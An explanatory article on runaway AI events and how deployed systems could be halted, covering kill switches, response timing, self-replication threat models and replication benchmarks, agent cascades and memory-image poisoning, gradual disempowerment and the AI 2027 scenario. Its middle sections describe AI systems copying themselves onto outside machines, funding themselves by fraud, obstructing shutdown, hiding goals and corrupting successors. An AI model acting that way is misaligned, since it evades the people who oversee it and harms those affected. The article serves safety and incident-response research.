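# Runaway AI events and how a deployed system could be halted

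## What a runaway event is and what it takes to halt one

A runaway AI event is an episode in which the harmful activity of an AI system grows or spreads faster than its operators can detect and stop it. A fault that is a nuisance at a company with staff on watch all night can therefore be a runaway event at a company without them. Most ideas for dealing with such events are called "kill switches". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) uses the term for any mechanism that can quickly interrupt an AI system or restrict its activity during a harmful incident. The name misleadingly suggests a single switch. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

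### How a deployed system runs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that the developer has adjusted using a vast number of examples. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto computers and gives it input. Each running copy is called an instance. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once, usually on specialised chips in data centres that the developer owns or rents from a cloud provider. Stopping one instance does not affect the file or the other instances.

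A model on its own only turns input into output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. An agent is a system whose software lets the model act over many steps with little supervision, for example by running code, browsing or sending messages. Agents are quickly becoming common, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safety practices for them as immature.

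An agent needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that identify an authorised user, to act on other computers. An agent with credentials for a company's cloud account can start new machines there, which a customer-service chatbot without them can't do. How far a misbehaving agent gets therefore depends heavily on its surroundings. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 22 incident reports in which agents had attempted or carried out actions outside their approved limits. In 13 of them the agent carried on when it could have stopped, and in 20 the environment let the unapproved action take effect.

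The risk also depends on the number of instances. If a single run has a chance $F$ of overstepping its limits, Bouke gives the chance that at least one of $N$ independent runs does so as $1-(1-F)^N$. If $F$ is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand runs is about 63 per cent. But copies of one model share their faults, so independence is doubtful, and without it the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

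Who can stop an instance depends first on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them and serves the model over the internet, it can refuse a customer, tighten a filter or withdraw the model from everyone at once. If the weights can be downloaded (an "open-weight" model), anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues call such a release irreversible. Hosting sites can take the weights down, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and their owners don't have to install any fix.

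A developer may be unable to switch off an agent even when the model's weights are not public. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that licenses its weights to a firm, which then runs a modified agent on leased hardware that the developer cannot shut down. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a runaway system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it.

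### Malfunctions, cascades and misuse

A runaway event takes more work to halt the longer it continues. An ordinary malfunction stays roughly the same size. For example, a chatbot that quotes the wrong refund policy does harm every day until someone corrects it, but the correction is no harder on Friday than on Monday.

A runaway event can grow in two ways. A single system can gain instances, credentials or machines, or a failure can spread from one system or agent to others in a cascade, with each failure causing more. For example, one trading agent's mistaken sale moves a price and other firms' agents react to it, though none of them has acquired anything new. Responders must find every copy of a growing system, but they may be able to stop a cascade by breaking the link between the systems, even if all of them keep running.

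Runaway events also differ in cause. They can be accidents or deliberate misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm and may restart it after a stop. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) further distinguishes accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems interact, from adversarial loss of control, in which the AI system works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which stop activity automatically when it crosses a preset limit and which operators can quickly reset. For an adversary that adapts, he recommends a planned series of escalating measures. The distinction is sensible in principle, but responders may not know in the first hour which kind they face.

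"Loss of control" is a contested term. Most plainly, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, and a runaway event may end before that point. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term wherever human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found so little agreement that it proposed degrees of loss of control instead, scoring twelve published scenarios on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A kill switch is useful only in the first two of its three degrees, which are "deviation",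 which people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction.

### Kinds of stop

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 framework for restricting models already in use, lists twenty measures, from blocking one user to destroying the model. Most belong to a few basic kinds, and the framework allows for both manual and automatic triggers.

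Pausing suspends instances and preserves their unfinished work so that operators can resume it. Throttling leaves the system running but caps its rate, for instance the number of requests per hour. Cutting access means blocking a customer, revoking an agent's credentials or removing a tool, while the model keeps serving everyone else. Shutting down ends the instances, whether by withdrawing the model from the market or by cutting power to the machines. After a shutdown, anyone who holds the weights can start the model again. Deleting the weights prevents this if the responder can reach every copy. Restoring service reverses a stop, sometimes only in part. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a company caps prompts for all customers except safety-critical ones, such as emergency services, and lifts the cap only after several months.

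Responders can intervene at different levels, from the model and the user's account down to the chip and the power supply. Feldgoise and colleagues note that wider interventions tend to bring more collateral damage. A broader stop is therefore not always safer. For example, cutting power to an agent halfway through transferring a hospital's patient records could leave the hospital with neither the old records nor the new ones. Engineers call a condition a "safe state" if a system can remain in it after a stop without causing further harm. For many AI deployments, someone would have to design that state beforehand.

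### The five steps and the time condition

Halting a runaway event takes five steps. A person or monitoring software must first detect the activity and recognise it as harmful. Then a person with authority must decide to stop it, or a rule written in advance must trigger the stop. Staff or software then carry out the stop, verify that the activity has stopped, and recover by repairing the damage and restoring service.

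The steps can overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a similar sequence and adds that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem. Deciding is currently difficult because there are no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, as Somani and colleagues found.

Recovery involves more than switching the system back on. For an agent that writes software, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a quarantine in which staff trace everything the instance has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every product and hold it until they have rechecked it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat recreates the conditions that preceded the stop.

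Only the first three steps race against the clock. The basic condition is

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}} < T_{\text{reach}}$$

where $T_{\text{reach}}$ is the time from the start of the harmful activity until it reaches machines that the responder does not control. Past that point the responder has to find the machines and then obtain the cooperation of their owners, or a court order. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. Colgan and colleagues accept the same limit for their own subject: if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

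Meeting the condition stops the spread but does not undo harm done in the meantime. For downloadable weights, the developer's $T_{\text{reach}}$ is zero from the start because the activity begins on someone else's machines, so only the person or company running the copy has any time to act.

Chemical engineers have worked with a similar inequality for decades. They use "process safety time" to mean the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act (the standard definition, reproduced in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*). *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) estimates how much of this time remains after an alarm by dividing the distance between the alarm point and the danger point by the rate of change. One compressor in the paper has an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C, so a rise of 4°C a minute (a rate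 chosen here for illustration) would leave ten minutes. The guideline the paper follows allows a human operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect and understand the problem, decide what to do, and act. The scenarios simulated for one distillation column left much less time than that, so an alarm to a human did not count as effective protection, and an automatic trip has to act instead.

The analogy is weak on timing because engineers can simulate how fast a column heats up, but nobody has a comparably tested model of how fast an agent will obtain new machines. $T_{\text{reach}}$ is therefore usually a guess.

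### An invented example

Suppose a freight company runs a delivery-planning agent on rented cloud machines, with credentials that let it start more machines when work piles up. At midnight a faulty instruction causes the agent to launch a copy of itself. The copies do the same, and the total doubles every two hours. The company's account has room for 64 copies, so it will be full at noon. Further copies will then start on a supplier's machines, for which the agent also has a login, so $T_{\text{reach}}$ is twelve hours.

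An alarm goes off at six in the morning, when the number of copies reaches eight. The engineer on call cannot tell whether the cause is a fault or a busy day, and has no authority to halt deliveries. The manager who has that authority agrees to the halt at ten. The cloud provider then needs three hours to lock the account, so the stop takes effect at one in the afternoon, an hour too late. The table compares this arrangement with four others.

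| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Execute | Total | Within 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 h | 4 h | 3 h | 13 h | No |
| Faster switch | 6 h | 4 h | 5 min | 10 h 5 min | Yes |
| Faster switch, alarm at 32 copies | 10 h | 4 h | 5 min | 14 h 5 min | No |
| Slow switch, engineer may decide | 6 h | 30 min | 3 h | 9 h 30 min | Yes |
| Circuit breaker at 8 copies | 6 h | 0 | 5 min | 6 h 5 min | Yes |

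The faster switch shortens execution by almost three hours but doesn't shorten the ten hours before it. With the later alarm, even an instantaneous switch would fail. Letting the engineer decide saves more time than the new switch and requires no new technology. The circuit breaker is the fastest option, but it will also halt deliveries on a day that is merely busy. Lowering its limit from eight copies to four would trigger it one doubling (two hours) earlier but cause more false alarms. The choice of switch doesn't change how long verification and recovery take, although an earlier stop leaves fewer copies to trace.

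Even the successful arrangements leave little margin by industrial standards. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time. Applied to the whole response, that rule would allow the freight company just under six hours, and the response takes longer than that in all five rows.

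There is some evidence that the decision is the slow part in real incidents too. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a study of AI tools for investigating cyberattacks, says that human decision-making and approval typically dominate total response time. OpenAI has tried to shorten this step since its agents compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Under its new rule, responders to an alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The rule limits how long the decision can take, but it doesn't help with an event that no monitor flags.

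### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Real values for these times have to come from several kinds of evidence. Scenario studies and mathematical models show how an event could grow if their assumptions hold, and which assumption matters most, but not how likely the event is. Market crashes, blackouts and plant accidents provide measured times and examples of stops that people have used, but the systems involved do not plan. Researchers can use formal theory to prove whether an agent of a given description would allow people to switch it off, but not whether any real model fits that description. Controlled experiments come closer to showing this. They can establish that a model sometimes obstructs a shutdown under test conditions, but they show much less about how often it would do so in ordinary use.

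The Hugging Face incident provides timings from an actual runaway event, but it is only one case. Records of companies suspending or withdrawing AI systems show which stops have worked, though they overrepresent cases that became public. Engineering studies can establish where a stop would act and what it would leave running. Statutes and court rulings can establish who may order a stop, although a legal power that nobody has used remains partly a matter of opinion. Proposals to pace AI development address the right-hand side of the inequality by trying to keep $T_{\text{reach}}$ from shrinking faster than responders can speed up. The evidence for these proposals is mostly argument and forecast, since no one has yet tried pacing at scale.

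## Scenario studies and models: how an event could grow or spread

The time responders have ($T_{\text{reach}}$) depends on how an event grows, which scenario writers and economists have tried to work out. An AI system could speed up its own development, copy itself onto other people's computers, set off failures in the systems connected to it, or become so embedded that people can't manage without it. These are different kinds of growth, so a stop would need a different target in each case.

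### Self-accelerating capability

The oldest of these ideas comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

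The argument shows that there could be a loop, but not that the loop would speed up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a better machine may still need longer to find the next one than its predecessor did. Economists had already built a model of this problem for ordinary research, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

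Here $A$ is the level of AI software, measured for example by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do, and $R$ is research effort. The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate; if it is below 1, the gain is smaller because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

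Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. Better software then gets proportionally more research out of the same machines, so $R$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, but slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller, even though AI does all the research. Researchers usually express this as the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the "returns to research effort", with progress accelerating when $r$ is above 1.

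Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that $\lambda$ is 1 and that the first doubling takes twelve months.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
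| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

The outcomes differ little after two doublings but greatly after ten, so someone watching noisy data for the first two years would struggle to tell accelerating growth from slowing growth. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is less than eight years, and $A$ becomes infinite within that time. No real quantity can do that, so the model must stop applying earlier, when some limit it leaves out takes effect.

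Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from every update, and give an $r$ of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the median estimates were above 1, but each rested on a single average growth rate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They put little trust in the underlying data, partly because counts of published papers miss ideas that come from other fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if $r$ stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress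 would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the strong assumption of full automation and separates two ways AI can improve. Capability, $\alpha$, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Progress on one can't substitute for progress on the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so less of each gets done.

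The hold-up has a formula. With unlimited computing power, AI could multiply the output of a human research staff by at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how far extra work on one task can compensate for missing work on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating 90 per cent allows about 370-fold. The last few human tasks therefore matter a great deal.

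In this model, an explosion requires two separate returns, one for capability and one for efficiency, to both exceed 1. Each return measures how many times capability or efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. From recent data, Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. The result depended heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for that rate produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

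The 49 per cent also leaves out what is probably the most serious obstacle, the computing power researchers need to run experiments. A million automated researchers who share the same data centre as before may spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can replace extra computing power, and two reasonable versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, the two were good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two became strict complements, and extra thinking achieved almost nothing without more computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but developers already extrapolate from very small ones with some success.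 Training runs also limit the pace of research, since they can take three months or more regardless of how capable the researchers are.

Better evidence exists on how much research AI already does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished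 models. Tadepalli's model would predict trouble from such unevenness, because the weak tasks limit what the strong ones can contribute.

The evaluation nonprofit METR examined a different company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible readings. A doubled pace is also possible whether $r$ is above or below the threshold of 1, since AI can speed up research for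 a while even when $r$ is below 1.

Judgment may be one of the slow tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, and it is hard to train for because success takes a long time to confirm.

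Faster research makes the other scenarios harder to handle, though it is not a runaway event in itself. It takes place on the developer's own machines, where it is technically easy to stop, and it may do no harm. But responders to a runaway event would face models much more capable than the ones they had tested a few months earlier. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing the research lose the expertise to notice faults in it, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors. In that case, switching off the original system would leave its successors running.

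### Copying onto outside machines

METR set out the best-known version of this scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In it, people lose control of a capable model because someone steals the weights, a developer publishes them, or the model escapes on its own. Copies of the model then make money, for instance through online fraud, and use it to buy computing power. They spread across many small, hard-to-find sites until there are enough of them to do serious damage. METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, provided that the models are competent at each step. According to PulseAugur's summary of the analysis, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down the hidden clusters.

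Copying is alarming because the number of copies can grow exponentially. If the number doubled every six hours (a rate chosen here for illustration), one copy would become 16 after a day, 4,096 after three days and nearly 17 million after six. Growth would continue at this rate only if every new copy found a machine to run on, somebody paid for it and nobody removed it.

Money can run out early. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, each copy needs a rented server at $10 an hour, and the first copy has stolen $10,000, the funds last about 44 hours, by which time there are 128 copies. Starting with $100,000 extends this by only twenty hours, to about 64, because each doubling also doubles the hourly bill. After that, the copies have to earn enough to cover their rent. If each earns $12 an hour, it keeps $2 and needs 35 days to save a week's rent for one more copy. The doubling time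 then rises from six hours to five weeks, which is slow enough for investigators and courts to act.

Copies on hijacked machines incur no rental costs, but a frontier model needs several specialised chips with a lot of memory, so an ordinary office computer can't run it. Suitable machines are mostly in data centres, and their owners tend to notice when expensive equipment is busy. If only 1,000 such machines are within reach and the growth rate falls in proportion to the share already in use (the standard logistic curve), there are about 800 copies after three days instead of 4,096. This limit is weaker for small models, and it loosens as software becomes more efficient, so the efficiency gains in Tadepalli's model would also enlarge the pool of machines that could run a runaway model.

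Defenders affect growth more than either money or hardware does. If they remove 40 per cent of the copies every six hours, the number grows by a factor of 1.2 per period instead of 2, and there are about nine copies after three days. If they remove more than half, the population shrinks. Starting late prolongs the effort. If defenders begin after two days, with 256 copies running, and remove 60 per cent every six hours, they need about six more days to get down to one copy, which is enough to restart the growth. Assuming a constant removal rate is also optimistic, since the last copies are likely to be the best hidden. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

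*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when AISI used only the hardest version of each. It was good at renting cloud machines but poor at passing identity checks and setting up lasting deployments. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025.

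Scores on separate tasks don't directly show how likely a model is to complete a whole sequence of them. If a model has to get through four stages and succeeds at each 60 per cent of the time, a single attempt has about a 13 per cent chance of success. But if it can try ten times without anyone noticing, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt raises an alarm, which a test in a sealed environment does not measure.

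METR came closer to real conditions in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* gives METR's main finding that agents inside these companies could plausibly launch small deployments of their own and might have reason to. METR did not find it plausible that the agents could keep them running against a determined effort to shut them down. It made this judgment before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

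Even if all of this is right, copying might not lead to catastrophe. Hidden copies would have to run on the little hardware they could get, while developers and defenders ran equally good or better models on vastly more chips. PulseAugur reports that METR gave this threat lower priority as a separate threshold for its evaluations and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. The gap in hardware is a good reason to doubt that the copies would grow powerful enough to threaten society, but a weaker reason to doubt that a runaway event could happen. If a few hundred copies were committing fraud from machines in a dozen countries, whoever launched the first one would already be unable to stop them.

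### Cascades among agents and dependent services

A cascade spreads as systems react to one another, and none of them needs to copy itself. Suppose a drug wholesaler's agent misreads a shipping notice and marks a delivery as cancelled. The agents of forty pharmacies respond sensibly to the apparent shortage by ordering double from a second wholesaler. That firm's agent responds to the jump in demand by rationing, and hospital agents then build up stocks. Only the first agent made a mistake, and there is no single misbehaving system to switch off.

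The size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If that number is $m$ and it is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

failures. The total is 2 when $m$ is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. At 1 or above, the failure can keep going until it runs out of systems to affect. Bringing $m$ down from 0.95 to 0.8 cuts the average cascade by three quarters without stopping a single agent. Delays, spending limits and a second source of data would all help to do this.

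Shared models raise $m$, because a message that misleads one agent is likely to mislead every other agent built on the same weights. Different models also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A company that uses one vendor's agent to check the work of another vendor's agent therefore gets less protection than it probably expects.

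Agents can pass on instructions as well as errors. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that talked to each other in random pairs. A single manipulated image in one agent's memory corrupted nearly all of them within about thirty rounds of conversation. The spread died out if agents recovered quickly enough relative to the rate at which they passed the image on, the same kind of threshold as $m = 1$. The simulation was close to a worst case, since the agents all ran the same model and talked to each other constantly. Real agents are more varied and mostly talk to a few fixed partners.

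*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of the subject, sorts failures into three kinds, which are poor coordination between agents with the same goal, conflict, and unwanted collusion. It also lists factors that make all three worse, such as network effects and feedback between agents that react to one another. In one of its case studies, a chain of models rewrote news articles one after another, and facts were lost even though no model had an incentive to deceive. This kind of fault is hard for a responder to spot because each rewrite looks acceptable on its own.

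In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents can be less safe than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or deflected them to others. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in groups of people. Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Since those remedies changed only how the team was organised, some of the risk of cascades seems to come from design choices that operators can easily reverse.

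Nobody has measured $m$ in a real network of AI agents, which is the weak point of the cascade scenario. Links between systems can carry corrections as well as errors, and human customers, rate limits and delays all dampen the spread of errors. A simulation in which every agent accepts what it receives is almost guaranteed to show a cascade. Cascades do occur in other tightly connected systems, such as markets and power grids, but they don't provide a value of $m$ for AI. Stix and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for possible cascades before a system is deployed, by mapping its connections to other AI and non-AI systems and attacking those connections in tests. Such a review would at least produce estimates of $m$ for particular systems, though each operator sees only its own part of the network.

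### Gradual dependence

The scenarios so far involve an event that somebody could in principle notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without one. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People can refuse to fill these roles, which gives them influence beyond their formal votes and rights. If AI does the work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people with it, and doing so weakens that influence. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less need to keep its citizens content, as is true of some states funded by oil.

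The changes reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI have money to spend on politics, and laws that favour AI speed up its adoption. This could happen without any AI system being hostile or even malfunctioning. The argument assumes that those who hold back keep losing out to competitors, and that people fail to coordinate against a trend that many of them can see. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible.

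Stopping an AI system therefore becomes more expensive every year. Suppose that a suspected fault in a payment system could cause £10 million of damage. If a stop costs £100,000, a manager who weighs only expected costs should order it when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1 per cent. Five years later, the firm has dismissed the staff who could process payments by hand, and the same stop costs £5 million. The manager should now wait until the chance exceeds 50 per cent. Collecting the extra evidence takes time, so $T_{\text{decide}}$ grows as well. The firm may also have lost its safe state, because it can no longer fall back on processing payments by hand.

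AI researchers already show this kind of dependence. EconoTimes reports that in a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff to keep the best coding agents. The group is small and unrepresentative, and people can be wrong about what they would do in a hypothetical situation, but these researchers would have to work without the agents if the company ever paused them.

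Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI into ever more critical roles, with broader permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". In that state, an AI system has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if no AI system had bad goals. They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. That follows if the vulnerability is permanent and malfunctions keep occurring, but it gives little indication of when control might be lost.

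The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, also expects loss of control to emerge gradually. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, modelled on the way intelligence agencies track threats. Level 1 covers worrying behaviour seen only in research, level 3 a consistent pattern across several real deployments, and level 5 the point at which corrective measures no longer work. The important step is from level 3 to level 4, where the ability to reverse course may start to break down, according to IST's *Q&A* (2026). Because the scale tracks how AI systems behave, it could miss Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which could unfold with every system behaving as intended. The number of organisations that can still operate without AI would be a better warning sign for that scenario.

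Critics of the scenario ask why people with capable and obedient AI advisers would drift into it without noticing, when they could ask those advisers to point out the danger and help organise a response. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition acts on everyone at once, so a person may see the problem and still lose by acting alone. The history of fossil fuels suggests that this can happen. But people often exaggerate when they call a response unaffordable. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies for weeks, at a cost most people would have called unthinkable in 2019. Shops and schools could reopen because their staff were still available and knew the work. Whether a society could make the same choice about AI would depend on how much of the older way of working it had kept.

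### How "AI 2027" has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to combine several of these mechanisms into one story. It follows, month by month, a fictional leading company that uses its models to speed up research. Each generation of models helps build the next, until people can no longer follow the work. The models come to pursue goals of their own and hide this. In one ending, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival, and humanity loses control and dies out. In the other, the company slows down and regains control.

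The scenario gives dates, so its predictions can be checked against events. In it, AI assistance makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026 and about three times as fast by early 2027, and the first AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the organisation behind the scenario, found that measurable progress in the first year had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By the autumn, progress appeared to have sped up. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario.

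That comparison is rough because METR compared the growth of capabilities with an earlier period, whereas the scenario's multiplier compares research with and without AI assistance. The early part of *AI 2027* seems to have been too fast for 2025 but about right for 2026, a better record than many critics expected. But that part mostly extrapolated trends. The claims that made the scenario famous, about concealed goals and a final loss of control, concern 2027 and later, and getting the trends right does not show that those events will happen.

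Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a story needs eight developments and each has a 90 per cent chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 43 per cent chance. Readers tend to judge the opposite, because a vivid chain of events feels more plausible than a bare claim. But a missed date doesn't refute the mechanism behind a scenario, since an explosion with an $r$ of 1.25 could still begin later, for example in 2031.

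Scenarios are more useful for testing a response than for forecasting. IST ran two tabletop exercises in which participants had to deal with an invented loss-of-control incident, and found a large gap in knowledge about what the consequences would be. Whether or not the scenario is likely, such an exercise can also show that a plan depends on a phone call nobody has the authority to make.

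## Case histories from markets, power grids and industrial plants

Investigators have timed several cascading failures in markets and power grids to the second. Nobody has measured how fast a failure spreads among AI agents, but markets and grids are fast and tightly connected, as AI agents are, and their operators have spent decades working out how to stop them.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

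At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, later reconstructed what followed, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then repeatedly resold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The higher volume made the program sell faster.

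The E-Mini lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. Some buyers came back, prices steadied, and the E-Mini began to recover shortly after trading resumed. The pause seems to have stopped the cascade even though the fund's program, which had set it off, went on selling until about 2:51 as prices rose.

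The cascade did not need a malfunction either. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved the same way that day as on the three previous trading days and did not cause the crash. The regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, but it warned, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, that five seconds might be too short after a big news event. A pause gives people time to notice that a price makes no sense. If the price is falling for a good reason, it will probably keep falling after the pause.

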